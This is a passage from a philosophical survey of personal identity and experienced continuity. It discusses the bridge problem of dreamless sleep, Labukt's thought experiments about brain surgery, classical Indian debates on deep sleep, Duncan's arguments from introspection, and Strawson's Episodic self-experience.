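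Gottlieb takes from Marya Schechtman a distinction between asking who did something and asking whether that person deserves blame, but it seems to count against him. A mother who finds a broken lamp first asks which child knocked it over, and only then whether that child is to blame. If Jane knocked it over during a seizure, or when she was too young to know better, she is not to blame, but she is still the right child to ask about. Gottlieb needs to show that the new John is not the right person to ask about. But he agrees that the new John is the same subject who killed Bill, which seems to answer the first question. The example may show only that John no longer deserves blame, which can also happen to someone who remains the same person in every sense.

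Gottlieb applies his view to patients in a vegetative state. In 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who met the clinical criteria for this diagnosis. When they asked her to imagine tasks, her brain activity matched that of healthy volunteers, and they concluded that she was conscious. Gottlieb says that even if she was conscious, she had lost what matters in survival unless she could make use of her experiences. But a patient who hears, understands and carries out an instruction seems to be making use of her experiences.

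## Sleep, anaesthesia and other gaps in consciousness, 2005 to 2023

A patient who hears and follows an instruction is conscious, whatever else she has lost, but a healthy person in dreamless sleep seems not to be. Suppose the listener falls asleep at midnight after the concert and sleeps without dreaming until eight. The specious present lasts only seconds, even on the longest estimates, so no chain of co-conscious experiences connects her last experience at night to her first in the morning. If being one person consists in having one unbroken stream of experience, she stopped existing at midnight and a different person woke up at eight.

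According to the PhilArchive abstract of Gustafsson's *Phenomenal Continuity and the Bridge Problem* (2011), any theory that analyses personal identity as phenomenal continuity has to deal with the ordinary interruptions of consciousness that we think people survive. He calls this the bridge problem. Only the constitutive reading has this problem. When the listener wakes in the morning, her memories and the familiar room are good evidence that she is the woman who went to bed. Her mind can also produce the idea of one lasting person across the gap, much as Hume's mind produced the idea of lasting furniture when he shut his eyes.

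### Capacities that nobody is using

Most defenders build the bridge from the capacity for consciousness. Dainton gave exact conditions in 2004, which Erdenk quotes. An experience producer is any object or system that can directly produce experience in response to internal or external changes. Several producers form one system at a time if their experiences are co-conscious at that time, or would be if the producers were active. A system at one time is directly linked to a system at a slightly later time if and only if

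- both are active, and the experiences they produce are co-conscious across time, or
- if both were active, the experiences they produced would be co-conscious across time.

Systems further apart belong to one self if a chain of direct links connects them. If the specious present lasts 0.7 seconds, spanning the listener's eight hours of sleep takes at least 41,143 links. Each link holds only because her brain would have produced experiences continuous with each other if it had been active at two neighbouring moments, not because it joins two experiences she actually had.

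The words "if it had been active" need limits. Someone could perhaps rearrange the atoms of a desk so that they produced experience, but that doesn't give the desk a capacity for consciousness now. Dainton and Duncan therefore distinguish triggering a capacity from creating one. On Duncan's definition, a person has the capacity at a time if and only if her parts are then arranged so that she is conscious, or would be if appropriately stimulated. Appropriate stimulation can't add or remove any of the parts directly responsible for consciousness, or rearrange them beyond the slight changes that any stimulation causes. An alarm clock, a splash of cold water and CPR all qualify, but a frontal lobe transplant doesn't if the frontal lobe is one of those parts.

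Duncan counts the capacities at two neighbouring moments as the same if stimulation would have produced a single stream. His test for this requires enough shared parts. A chain of such connections links the listener to her eight-year-old self, even if few of the same parts remain.

Duncan requires an intact capacity for experience at every moment, but Dainton and Bayne also accept a second-order capacity. A thing has this if it lacks the ordinary capacity but will acquire it under normal background conditions "if left to its own devices", as an injured brain does when it heals by itself. In *The Phenomenal Self*, Dainton considers also accepting a defective capacity, which a thing has if it cannot produce experience but could after alterations "of a fairly minor sort", whatever causes them.

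### Other ways to get through the night

Gustafsson's own proposal, which does not use capacities, is that dreamless sleep need not interrupt phenomenal continuity, because the last experience before it and the first one after it can be co-conscious, as if no time had passed between them. Locke had already noticed that the two moments seem to adjoin. Under the condition that Erdenk quotes, an experience is connected to the nearest experience in time that the same brain produces.

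Erdenk objects that the brain, rather than experience, then makes the sleeper and the waker the same person. That seems right if the condition is meant to hold regardless of how the two experiences feel. If the experiences must instead be felt together, we need evidence that they are. The philosopher Labukt points out that Gustafsson offers only a few introspective reports. More reports might not help, since a sleeper who seems to start afresh may only have forgotten her last dream. James's example of Peter, who connects at once with his own past when he wakes, isn't evidence either, because Peter could be remembering that past.

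One could also accept that the listener does not exist between midnight and eight. Something would still have to make the woman who begins to exist at eight the same person as the woman who stopped existing at midnight. Duncan rejects gaps in a person's existence, but he explains how someone who accepts them could adapt his theory. They could allow links between moments that are not adjacent, as long as the later capacity depends causally on the earlier one or shares parts with it. Another suggestion is that the same matter must produce consciousness before and after the gap.

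Galen Strawson holds that a self lasts no longer than an unbroken stretch of experience. One dreamless sleep a night for eighty years would therefore give a human being more than 29,000 selves. Strawson admits that this view is very revisionary. It keeps the constitutive reading in its purest form and allows one self to hear the whole ten-second note, but it implies that a different self would hear a concert the following week.

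John Foster appealed to an indivisible soul that produces the experiences on both sides of the gap. That solves the problem if such souls exist, but identity then depends on the sameness of the soul rather than on phenomenal continuity. A sleeper also could not tell from her experience whether one soul had lasted through the night, because, as Kant argued, one soul could pass its states to another as one elastic ball passes its motion to the next.

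### Surgery while nobody is conscious

In 2023 Labukt tested these accounts of how a person survives a gap in consciousness with a series of imaginary operations. In the first, aliens anaesthetise you and Barack Obama. They destroy all of you except the neural basis of your capacity for consciousness, which they keep in a vat and then use to replace the same part of Obama's brain. A couple of hours later, someone wakes up and thinks back to being re-elected as president. The case tests whether an intact capacity for consciousness is enough for survival. On Dainton's and Duncan's conditions it is, so the person who wakes up is you.

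Labukt expects more people to doubt this than if your experience had continued throughout the operation. Unger's warning came from the same conflict of reactions, and the Obama case does not resolve it. Defenders of the stream can still rely on the version in which you stay conscious, while critics can rely on the one in which you are unconscious.

The next cases test whether a capacity can pass from one set of neurons to another. In the first, aliens replace every neuron in the consciousness-producing part of your brain with a perfect copy, one at a time, over ten seconds, while you are under anaesthetic. In the second, they remove the whole part and put in a perfect copy ten seconds later. In the third, they replace the neurons one at a time while you sit with your eyes closed, enjoying a piece of chocolate, and the taste continues without interruption.

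Dainton's and Duncan's conditions allow you to survive both gradual replacements but not the sudden one, because in the gradual cases each set of neurons is almost the same as the one before. Jeff McMahan, who also bases survival on the capacity for consciousness, requires any complete replacement to be much slower, so on his view you survive none of the three. Labukt's reactions fit neither position. With the chocolate, it seems that you would continue with the experience, whereas under anaesthetic the gradual replacement seems as bad as the sudden one. Yet it would be strange if dozing off during the procedure killed you. On any view, we have to give up one of these reactions.

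If the anaesthetic had worn off five seconds into the gradual replacement, someone would have woken up with nearly all the neurons of the moment before, whereas during the sudden replacement there would have been nobody to wake. Labukt thinks the mere possibility of consciousness is too flimsy to decide whether you survive. But an ordinary night's sleep also contains only that possibility, and few people worry about it. If the gradual replacement alarms us and sleep doesn't, it is probably because we assume that our neurons stay where they are while we sleep.

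Labukt's last four cases all begin with you in hospital, under anaesthetic, waiting for surgeons to remove your tonsils. In each, someone wakes up at the time you would have woken anyway, with exactly the same brain matter in the same arrangement. The cases differ only in what happens in between.

In the first case, the surgeon accidentally gives you a drug that slightly changes the structure of the parts of your brain responsible for consciousness. Your brain could not produce consciousness even without the anaesthetic, but it releases a chemical that reverses the damage. Duncan requires the capacity for consciousness to remain intact, which implies that the surgeon has killed you and that a new person wakes up. He accepts this result for Aurora, a woman who loses the capacity through a brain injury and then heals, though he admits that some people will think it wrong. Dainton and Bayne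 find it "highly implausible" in a similar case. Some reversible comas probably involve damage of this kind. Nobody knows which ones, but relatives still hope that the patient will come back.

In the second case, your brain cannot repair itself, so the surgeon notices the mistake and quickly gives you the chemical. You no longer have the second-order capacity, because your brain would not have recovered on its own, so you die. It seems arbitrary that your life should depend on whether a chemical comes from your own brain or from a surgeon. Dainton and Bayne could count the surgeon among the normal background conditions, but then the same injury would be survivable in a good hospital and fatal in a field, even if someone happened to pass through the field with the right drug.

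In the third case, the surgeon mistakenly aims a laser at your brain instead of your tonsils, damaging it until it is hardly closer to producing consciousness than your liver is. A machine that scanned you earlier then puts every atom back in place. This case tests the defective-capacity view, which implies that you die because the repairs are not minor. Labukt thinks you would survive, but is less confident than in the earlier cases.

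In the fourth case, the surgeon decides that a demon lives in the consciousness-producing part of your brain, removes the part and dissolves it in a tank of acid. The machine then rebuilds it down to the last particle. Not even a defective capacity for consciousness remains in the meantime, so the case tests whether survival needs an unbroken chain of capacities. Labukt finds the case disturbing but struggles to see how it could be bad for you. Only a view that relies on the sameness of matter supports this judgement.

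| Case | Intact capacity required | Second-order capacity also allowed | Defective capacity also allowed | Same matter required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant under anaesthetic | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| Gradual replacement, unconscious | survives | survives | survives | dies |
| Sudden replacement, unconscious | dies | dies | dies | dies |
| Gradual replacement, conscious | survives | survives | survives | dies |
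| Brain repairs itself | dies | survives | survives | survives |
| Surgeon repairs brain | dies | dies | survives | survives |
| Laser, then machine | dies | dies | dies | survives |
| Acid, then machine | dies | dies | dies | survives |

(The first three columns give Dainton's and Duncan's verdicts on replacement. McMahan's would differ.)

Ordinary metabolism probably replaces most of the matter in these parts of the brain within months, which is a problem for the last column. If survival requires the same matter, no one survives from birth to the age of five. We could make an exception for slow replacement, but suppose that aliens collect your discarded matter over several years and reassemble it in a new body. Both people would then be you, the new one because she has your old matter and the one in your old body because the replacement was slow.

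Accepting defective capacities also creates problems. In the Obama case, the aliens could now destroy much of the neural basis of your consciousness as well, and patch up what was left with Obama's own neurons. It is even less clear that you would be the one to wake up. Labukt objects that the capacity must be very easy to keep if people are to survive comas and accidents, but the easier it is to keep, the less plausible it is that keeping it guarantees survival. There is also no obvious point at which damage becomes too great. Dainton accepts that there would be a wide range of borderline cases, and counts this against the view. Duncan, defending his own theory, replies that nearly every theory of personal persistence has borderline cases, including theories on which we are animals.

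Labukt's verdict on the acid is the easiest to resist. If the machine had used new atoms, the patient would have woken up feeling the same, and defenders of the stream would call her a replica. After the original atoms have drifted around a tank for a few minutes in no particular order, it is hard to see how their return could make her experience a continuation of the original person's. If so, a defender can accept the third and fourth deaths and concentrate on the first two, in which the damage is small and the brain stays in one piece. The idea of a defective capacity gives the right result in those two cases, though it is somewhat vague.

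### Giving up the bridge

Crone (2012), in *Phenomenal Self-Identity Over Time*, objects that Dainton cannot properly deal with real interruptions in the stream. She recommends that we stop looking for a criterion of identity and instead ask what it is to have a sense of being the same over time. On her account, this sense involves both experiential continuity and the experiential features of episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's life. The listener who wakes on Monday and recalls the note as something she heard on Sunday can have this sense, even though no experience lasted through the night.

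Crone's account plausibly describes how sleepers take up their lives again, but it gives up the constitutive reading, on which the experience of time makes someone the same person over time. A replica who woke up with copied memories could have the same sense of being the same person, and she would be wrong. Defenders of the capacity view can answer that Crone has changed the question, since the sleeper wants to know whether she will wake up tomorrow, as well as whether someone will wake up feeling that they are her.

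Stokes (2014), in *Crossing the bridge*, thinks that neither Dainton nor Strawson needed to make such awkward adjustments. He argues that the first-person perspective is tied to a particular time, and that the identity we experience and the identity a theory describes need not belong to the same object. When the listener remembers the concert and feels that she was there, the self she finds in the memory need not be whatever a metaphysician says persists through the night. A theory therefore doesn't have to find one object that is both. But her feeling also doesn't settle the metaphysical question, so a defender of the constitutive reading gains little from this distinction.

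### "I slept peacefully"

These ways of bridging gaps are unnecessary if experience never stops. Some apparent breaks leave the chain of experience intact. Erdenk describes a woman who could not see movement after brain damage. She saw only separate frames of a scene and had great difficulty crossing the road until she learned to judge how near the cars were by the sound growing louder. Her hearing remained continuous, so one sense could maintain the chain while another failed. In epileptic absence seizures, however, patients seem to lose the flow of experience altogether for a few seconds.

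Classical Indian philosophers argued about whether deep sleep is a gap in consciousness. In *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness* (2015), the philosopher of mind Evan Thompson traces the dispute to a commentary on the *Yoga Sutras* from the third or fourth century. People wake up and say "I slept peacefully and I did not know anything." According to the Yoga school, they know this from memory. The school argued that we can remember only what we have experienced, so there must have been some awareness during the sleep, though it had no object.

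Nyaya philosophers replied that the sleeper infers it. Thompson sets out the inference in the five steps of a standard Nyaya argument:

1. While I was in dreamless sleep, I knew nothing.
2. This is because I was not awake, or because my senses and mind had shut down.
3. Whenever that is so, I know nothing.
4. Fainting and a blow to the head are examples.
5. So while I was in dreamless sleep, I knew nothing.

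Philosophers of Advaita Vedanta, a school that identifies the self with pure consciousness, asked how a sleeper could know that she had been in a special state or that her senses had shut down. If she infers the special state from having known nothing, she is arguing in a circle. If she infers that her senses shut down because they feel refreshed, she must already have learned that refreshed senses have been inactive, but she was never awake to observe her own inactive senses. Remembering nothing doesn't prove that she experienced nothing, either. The philosophers concluded that she remembers not knowing anything.

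The last of these objections is good, but the charge of circularity seems to fail. The listener can look at the clock and see that it is eight. She has watched other people sleep through conversations and seen how they feel afterwards. None of this requires her to remember her own sleep. Thompson answers that she also has an immediate, first-hand impression of having just been asleep, and compares this impression to Husserl's retention. Her waking awareness would retain the end of the sleep as it retains a note that has just stopped. He adds that this would not show that she was conscious all night.

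Both positions reflected broader views of the self. Nyaya philosophers thought of the self as a substance that is conscious only some of the time, so it could persist through sleep without continuous consciousness. For the Advaita school, a gap in consciousness would be a gap in the self. But the school also held that the sense of "I" stops in deep sleep, so it had to explain how anyone could remember that *she* slept well. It answered that the sense of "I" returns on waking and immediately appropriates the lingering impression of sleep. This resembles James's view that a present thought appropriates past ones, and it means that the mind adds the "I" in "I slept peacefully" afterwards. The school regarded that "I" as a mistake and the pure consciousness beneath it as the real self.

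Thompson drops the metaphysics but keeps the suggestion that some dreamless sleep may involve a minimal bodily feeling of being alive. He answers the objection that impressions of sleep are unreliable by saying that the Yoga argument needs only the possibility of an accurate memory of dreamless sleep. This reply assumes what the argument was meant to establish, because an accurate memory of experience in dreamless sleep is possible only if such experience is possible.

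### What the laboratory can and cannot find

Windt, Nielsen and Thompson (2016), in *Does consciousness disappear in dreamless sleep?*, argue that several kinds of experience, some distinct from dreaming, can occur in all stages of sleep, so dreamless sleep need not be unconscious unless we define it that way. Windt herself suggests that the simplest experience in dreamless sleep might be "pure subjective temporality", a bare sense of now and of duration with no further content. One of her examples is a lucid dreamer who had lost even the dream body and felt like a dot of consciousness among countless greyish dots, and then no longer like any particular dot.

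Windt's other candidates are white dreams, in which people wake up sure that they were dreaming but cannot say what about, and the experience of people with insomnia. Insomnia patients who are woken when recordings show them to be asleep often insist that they were awake. They also tend to overestimate how long they took to fall asleep and underestimate how long they slept. They may be misjudging, or they may be reporting, more or less correctly, that some part of them kept registering the passage of time.

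The usual evidence for a gap in consciousness is what people report when woken and what they remember later. When researchers in a sleep laboratory wake people from the deepest stages of sleep and ask what was going through their minds, they tend to report short fragments of thought or nothing at all. Thompson objects that the question directs them to what they were thinking about, and that researchers might get different answers by asking what they were feeling. He also points out that a person can be conscious and remember nothing of it. At low doses of some general anaesthetics, patients can carry on a conversation by hand signals during an operation and later deny that they were ever awake. Judging by their memory alone, we would wrongly conclude that they had been unconscious throughout.

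The second kind of evidence is physical. In experiments published in 2005, Massimini and colleagues stimulated a small region of the brain and recorded the electrical response. When people were awake, the response lasted about 300 milliseconds and spread to distant regions in a changing pattern. In deep sleep, it was stronger at first but stayed near the stimulated region and ended after 150 milliseconds. Supporters of integrated information theory take this as a sign that consciousness has faded, because the parts of the brain have largely stopped affecting one another. Thompson replies that widespread activity may be necessary only for experiences that people can report, and not for a very simple feeling that they cannot attend to at the time.

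A 2013 study by Ferrarelli and colleagues gives slight support to the idea that some awareness can continue during sleep. They recorded brain activity in highly experienced Buddhist meditators and in people who did not meditate. During non-REM sleep, which includes the deepest stages, the meditators had more gamma activity (fast brain waves) towards the back of the head, and those who had trained longer had more of it. Gamma activity often accompanies conscious thought, so the meditators may have kept some awareness while asleep. The extra activity could equally reflect a lasting change in their brains unrelated to what they experienced.

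Given these findings, it is unsafe to assume that every dreamless night passes without experience, but they give much less support to the claim that the stream of consciousness continues all night. For the stream to connect the listener at midnight with the listener at eight, experience could never lapse for longer than a specious present. A few minutes of experiencing bare duration at three in the morning would still leave gaps before and after. The patient who signals with her hand also has a gap in her stream if she is deeply unconscious ten minutes later. And nobody has a way to distinguish an unbroken, unremembered, contentless experience from no experience at all.

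### Whether a capacity is experienced time

A violin in its case can still produce music, and nobody thinks it stops existing between concerts. Those who ground identity in the capacity for experience can fairly say that they treat the sleeping listener the same way. But the violin is the same one that was played last night because of the history of a particular piece of wood, not because of the music it would have made. The question is whether the sleeper's identity also depends on something other than a capacity.

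At three in the morning, the sleeping listener is not experiencing time. She has only the capacity to experience it if something wakes her, and she has that capacity because of the state of her brain, just as a glass that nobody ever drops is fragile because of how its molecules hold together. If the capacity grounds her identity through the night, and her brain grounds the capacity, then her brain grounds her identity. Grice's appeal to memories that a state "would contain" had the same consequence. Duncan stays agnostic about whether brains, souls or something else underlie the capacity, but he distinguishes one person's capacity from another's by the parts responsible for it, so his account still relies on some underlying thing, whatever it turns out to be.

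Dainton has a better answer, because he identifies capacities by the experiences they would produce. On his view, the listener would survive a gradual change from neurons to silicon, provided that the experiences on either side of each small change would have been co-conscious. She would not survive a change that left every neuron in place but made her later experiences unable to join the earlier ones. Experienced continuity therefore has a real role, since it determines which physical changes matter and the condition for her survival cannot be stated without it. But breaking has the same role in the definition of fragility, and just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, her capacities can persist without producing any experience.

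The constitutive reading therefore has to be weakened to account for sleep. While the listener is awake, a defender can still claim that her experiences make her one person by flowing into one another. While she sleeps, something that can produce experience keeps her in existence, and the available evidence suggests that it is her brain. If her brain can do this for eight hours without the stream of experience, it is natural to suspect that it was also doing so during the concert. The defender's best evidence against this is the chocolate case, in which the experience of tasting seemed to carry the taster from one set of neurons to another. But Labukt's reaction to the same replacement under anaesthetic makes it hard to rely on that evidence with much confidence.

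## Does introspection reveal a self that lasts? 1997 to the present

People react in conflicting ways to stories about brain surgery, so a defender of experienced continuity would do better with evidence that doesn't depend on such stories. The obvious candidate is the listener's awareness of herself. If she could notice that she was there from the beginning of the note to the end, we wouldn't need her reactions to stories about aliens.

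It is easy to overstate what the listener notices. The claim that her experience lasts is different from the claim that she seems to herself to last, and both are different from the claim that she does last. When she is absorbed in the music, her hearing goes on for ten seconds, but she may have no sense of herself. The replica that wakes up on Mars seems to itself to have lasted for years, though it has only just begun to exist. Nearly everyone believes that the listener lasts through dreamless sleep, when she has no experience. Anyone who argues from introspection has to start with what her experience is like and show that she really lasts.

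### Thinking that two and two make four

Duncan (2014), in *I Think, Therefore I Persist*, argues that a single short thought is enough. Suppose you are lying in bed and you think that 2 + 2 = 4. In outline, his argument is this:

1. You can be certain that you are thinking that 2 + 2 = 4.
2. Thinking this takes time, if only a few milliseconds.
3. To think it, you have to be the subject of the whole thought for as long as it takes.
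4. So you can be certain that you last at least that long.

Duncan supports the third step by comparing thinking to running a mile. Someone who stops halfway has not run a mile, and someone who gets only as far as "2 + 2" has thought a different, shorter thought.

The argument is unusual in the certainty of its first step. More ordinary evidence that you have lasted can be disputed. If you have been digesting lunch for two hours, you have existed for two hours, and if you remember yesterday, you existed yesterday. But someone whose theory says otherwise can reply that a series of very similar people did the digesting, that your memory is wrong about whose day it was, or even that the universe began five minutes ago. Duncan thinks that no such story could leave you merely seeming to think that 2 + 2 = 4, because seeming to think it is thinking it, just as seeming to be in pain is being in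 pain. He also relies on immunity to error through misidentification. When you feel a pain, you can't be right that somebody is in pain but wrong that it is you, in the way you can be right that a face in a mirror is scratched but wrong about whose face it is.

To test a theory of identity, Duncan imagines that a change that would be fatal if the theory were true happens in the middle of a thought. Suppose we are physical things that cannot survive the loss of any part, and you lose an atom from the tip of your nose while thinking that 2 + 2 = 4. Then the person who began the thought is not the one who finished it, so you did not think that 2 + 2 = 4. But you know that you did, so the theory is false. Duncan argues in the same way against animalism, using the aliens who spare only your cerebrum, and against memory theories, using a neuroscientist who erases your memories. For readers who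 find the aliens outlandish, he mentions evidence that some people have stayed conscious briefly after decapitation.

In his later defence of the phenomenal approach, Duncan extends the result by transitivity. If the thinker at each moment is the same as the thinker a few milliseconds later, then one person lasts for as long as the stream of consciousness continues unbroken. This would make the evidential reading true in a very strong form, because a conscious person could be certain that she was lasting. It would not establish the constitutive reading, because, as Duncan allows, an immaterial substance or a brain might be what makes the thinker last.

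The extension is less secure than the original argument. Your certainty covers only what happens within one thought, so something has to connect that thought to the next, as overlapping experiences would. A more serious problem arises if surgeons divide the listener's brain halfway through the thought, and Lefty and Righty each finish it. It seems to each of them that she had the whole thought. By Duncan's argument, each is the woman who began it, so they are identical with each other. Dainton accepts this conclusion. If we reject it, at least one of them is wrong about something that Duncan says nobody can get wrong. Duncan suspects that a stream of consciousness cannot divide, and he needs that to be true to avoid this problem.

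### A relay of thinkers

A series of brief subjects, each inheriting the contents of the one before, is a harder test because it requires no surgery. Kant imagined something similar with his elastic balls, and some philosophers have believed that we are like this. According to *An Enduring Self*, Charles Hartshorne took the self to be a stream of momentary experiences, roughly ten to twenty a second, each containing its predecessors. At that rate each experience lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds, which is long enough to contain a thought that takes only a few milliseconds. So Duncan's argument does not count against Hartshorne's view unless we choose a longer thought.

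Duncan considers a case in which the subjects are much briefer. One thinks "two", another thinks "and two", and a third thinks "make four", with a vivid impression of what came before. It seems to the third that she has just thought that 2 + 2 = 4. Duncan says that she would be wrong, since she thought only part of it, but that nobody can make this mistake.

She can't be wrong that "make four" is her own thought. But by then "two" is over, and her awareness of it may be a retention or a very fresh memory. That awareness may not guarantee that "two" was her thought, since Jane was aware from the inside of lightning that only Paul had seen. Immunity to error is plausible for what someone is thinking now, but it is much less obvious that it extends even a few milliseconds into the past.

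Duncan replies that a short thought seems to come whole, so we are directly aware of all of it and don't have to remember how it began. He rejects the retentional model because it puts a representation of the thought in each instant. He says each representation would itself be a thought, so you would think that 2 + 2 = 4 many times when you meant to think it once. But this follows only if seeming to think something is the same as thinking it. If that principle is true, the third thinker has the whole thought in the instant she exists, so thinking it doesn't take time. If it is false, Duncan loses his reason for saying that she can't be mistaken. He could avoid both problems by saying that no brief subject could have this impression, because the impression takes as long as the thought. But that amounts to accepting the extensional model of experience, and nobody can be certain by introspection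 alone that this model is correct.

Others have doubted the premises for different reasons. Pruss (2022) considers the possibility that introspection lags slightly behind what it reports. Someone who notices a pain could then doubt whether she had it. She couldn't even be certain that she thinks she had a pain, because she would become aware of that thought after a delay too. Some introspection may involve no delay, but Pruss points out that we can doubt this as well. Peter Geach doubted that thoughts have durations of the usual kind. In a passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2021), he agreed that a mental image might last as long as a beetle takes to cross a table, but thought it nonsense to say that a person "was thinking" a given thought for that long. Duncan can avoid Geach's objection by using a sound or an itch, since he says that any conscious experience will do, but the relay of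 subjects is just as much of a problem for these.

Another of Duncan's arguments doesn't depend on how we are aware of our own thoughts. Suppose you are alone in a cinema and an image of a peach flashes onto the screen. In normal light, an image must stay in view for about 10 milliseconds before people can detect it, and for about 40 before they can tell what it is. So if you see that it is a peach, you already existed about 40 milliseconds ago. On the relay theory, one subject takes in the first of the light and another has the experience. Duncan objects that nobody would then have seen the peach.

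The laboratory figures measure how long light has to reach the eye, though, and the eye could stay the same while one subject replaced another. A camera still takes one picture if a second photographer takes over halfway through a long exposure. You also can't tell by introspection whether you are seeing a peach or hallucinating one. The argument may still give you good evidence that you have lasted for 40 milliseconds, but most of that evidence comes from experiments on eyesight.

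### A self made of temporal parts

If introspection showed that we last, it might also show how we last. In *An epistemic argument for enduring human persons*, Rosenkrantz (2005) argues that it rules out perdurance. He claims that people have privileged access to their own identity over time because each of us is directly conscious of herself, through inner awareness or personal memory. Being directly conscious of something means being conscious of that thing itself, not of something else in its place. A perduring person is identical with the complete series of her temporal parts, but she can't be conscious of all of them, since most of her life is out of reach at any moment. So a perduring person is never directly conscious of herself. Since we are directly conscious of ourselves, Rosenkrantz concludes that we endure.

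This seems to demand too much of direct consciousness. If a person has to be aware of every temporal part, it is hard to see why she shouldn't also have to be aware of every spatial part, including her spleen. By that standard, only something without parts could be directly conscious of itself, which is a much stronger conclusion than endurance. The relay of subjects is also a problem, because each subject is brief enough that she could be directly conscious of the whole of herself and still wrongly believe that she had been there all along. The argument therefore depends on its opening claim that we have privileged access to our identity over time, which a believer in the relay would not accept.

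If Rosenkrantz were right, his conclusion could also be a problem for the constitutive reading. Merricks (1999) argues in *Endurance, Psychological Continuity, and the Importance of Personal Identity* that if persons endure, their identity over time can't be analysed as psychological continuity. If it can't be analysed as phenomenal continuity either, the listener could know from the inside that she lasts, even though her lasting would not consist in the flow of her experience.

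Roderick Chisholm used a birdcall to make a related point in 1971. A man who hears "bobwhite" knows that whoever heard "bob" also heard "white". Smith (2010), in *Chisholm's Phenomenal Argument Revisited*, turns this into a dilemma for believers in temporal parts. On their view, he says, one part hears "bob" and another hears "white", so nothing hears both. But nobody can have a complex experience without having the experiences that make it up, just as nobody can experience the sights, sounds and smells of a circus together without experiencing the smells. So on their view nobody hears "bobwhite". Smith concludes that they must say either that persons don't have experiences or that a person lasts no longer than a single unchanging experience.

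Mark Heller had already answered Chisholm with a version of the relay. In it, God creates a man at the moment when "white" sounds, with a memory trace of "bob". The man thinks he heard the whole call. Smith replies that he didn't, because seeming to remember "bob" is not hearing it. If the trace were rich enough to give him the sound itself, he would hear both syllables at once. Husserl raised this same objection about the chord, and he meant his account of retention to answer it. Smith does not rule out that the created man retains "bob" in Husserl's sense.

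Believers in temporal parts can also reject Smith's starting point. *The epistemic objection against perdurantism* (Tullio and Soriani 2024) describes the usual view, on which a person has whatever experiences her parts have, so one person hears both syllables. Smith himself exempts stage theorists from his dilemma. The experience of hearing a birdcall seems to favor none of these accounts of persistence over the others.

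Tullio and Soriani discuss another worry, which also bears on the relay. If a person has temporal parts, her parts share her experiences, and each of them believes "I am a person". There are a great many parts and only one person, so how does she know that she isn't a part? The worry depends on a principle about evidence, such as that she ought to give equal credence to every situation that fits her experience. But that principle also implies that she doesn't know she has hands, since she could be a brain in a vat. Restricting it to situations in the actual world doesn't help much, because some cosmological theories predict vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, conscious things that form by chance out of chaos, and many of them would have experiences just like hers. Tullio and Soriani find no plausible principle that supports the worry.

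The listener can say the same about a relay of subjects. Her experience fits the relay as well as it fits one lasting listener, but if that alone ruled out knowledge, she would know almost nothing. The relay therefore need not refute the evidential reading, as long as the reading requires only good evidence rather than Duncan's certainty.

### People who do not feel that they last

Galen Strawson, who has written since 1997 about the experience of being a self, thinks that people differ in what they find when they introspect, whereas Duncan and Rosenkrantz assume that everyone finds much the same thing. People Strawson calls Diachronics feel that the self they now are was there in the further past and will be there in the further future. Episodics do not feel this, although they know that the same human being was there. He counts himself among the Episodics and says that as a subject of experience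 he feels "continually new". He cites Henry James, who described one of his own masterpieces as the work of "quite another person than myself".

Sydney Shoemaker doubted this. He thought it was a mistake to take Henry James so literally, and said he had no idea what such experience would be like unless it was pathological. Stokes (2010), in *What's Missing in Episodic Self-Experience?*, finds Strawson's descriptions of Episodic experience lucid, but complains that Strawson says too little about what it is like to be a Diachronic, which makes it hard to tell what Episodics are supposed to lack.

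Schroer sides with Strawson in *Reductionism in Personal Identity* and gives a personal example. When he decides late at night to have one glass of wine too many, he feels sorry for the poor soul who will have the hangover, as if it were somebody else. Many people will recognise the feeling, but it is weak support for Strawson, because someone can feel distant from tomorrow's headache and still prepare for it by putting aspirin by his bed. The evidence for Episodics consists of reports like this from a few articulate people, and Shoemaker's suspicion that the reports are partly figures of speech seems reasonable.

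Even if we take the reports at face value, they concern the further past and future. Strawson allows that one self can last through an unbroken stretch of experience, so an Episodic could feel that she is the same listener throughout the note. The disagreement is about whether she feels that she is the woman who heard a concert last year.

If there are Episodics, the sense of having lasted is poor evidence of anything but temperament. Strawson, who calls himself Episodic, has presumably lasted as well as a Diachronic of the same age, whatever lasting involves. But the evidential reading does not need this feeling. An Episodic who remembers last year's concert and finds the ticket in her coat has as much reason as anyone to conclude that she was there.

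### Telling a story about oneself

Schroer uses Episodics to find out where the feeling of lasting comes from. He considers the theory that a person is a series of brief stages, joined by psychological connections of the kind Parfit described. This theory makes it puzzling why the present stage should dread a pain that another stage will feel. Many philosophers think that seeing a tree justifies the belief that there is a tree, unless there is reason for doubt. Schroer suggests that the feeling of lasting might similarly justify the belief that one lasts, and so justify the dread.

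Schroer argues that psychological continuity doesn't automatically produce this feeling. Strawson remembers his past, keeps most of his beliefs from day to day and carries out long plans, such as writing books. He has as much psychological continuity as anyone, yet he still feels new. He can remember falling out of a boat, with the water rushing up to meet him, without feeling that it happened to the self he is now. He adds that such a memory can be full of emotion and still not feel like his own past. If so, William James was wrong to think that "warmth and intimacy" are what make Peter take his memories as his own.

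Drawing on Marya Schechtman's work, Schroer proposes that we feel ourselves to last when we connect our experiences in a story about ourselves. He retells the boating accident with a man who grew up on sailing boats, won regattas and takes pride in his skill. As he falls, the man assumes that a lifeline has snapped, because he knows where to put his feet. He fears his crew's teasing more than drowning. Later he is ashamed, since he believes real sailors do not fall off boats. His story shapes how he experiences the fall and how he remembers it, and Schroer thinks that as a result the man feels that the fall happened to him. Telling such a story is sufficient for the feeling but not necessary, since some people may be born with a tendency to have it.

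Strawson objects that some Episodics, such as Jack Kerouac, look for patterns in their lives. Schroer answers that looking for patterns need not involve telling a story, and that Strawson doesn't say which of these Kerouac did. A greater difficulty is that the sailor seems to be ashamed because he already takes himself to be the man who fell, which is what his shame was supposed to explain.

The proposal also weakens the justification that Schroer wanted. If a man feels that he has lasted because he tells a story in which he has lasted, the feeling adds little evidence that the story is true. Similarly, a witness's vivid impression of a burglar counts for little if it came from retelling the case to his friends, though his account may still be true. On this view, the feeling of lasting fits the constructive reading better than the evidential one, though the mind constructs the lasting self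 from a plot rather than from the flow of one moment into the next.

### Time passing someone by

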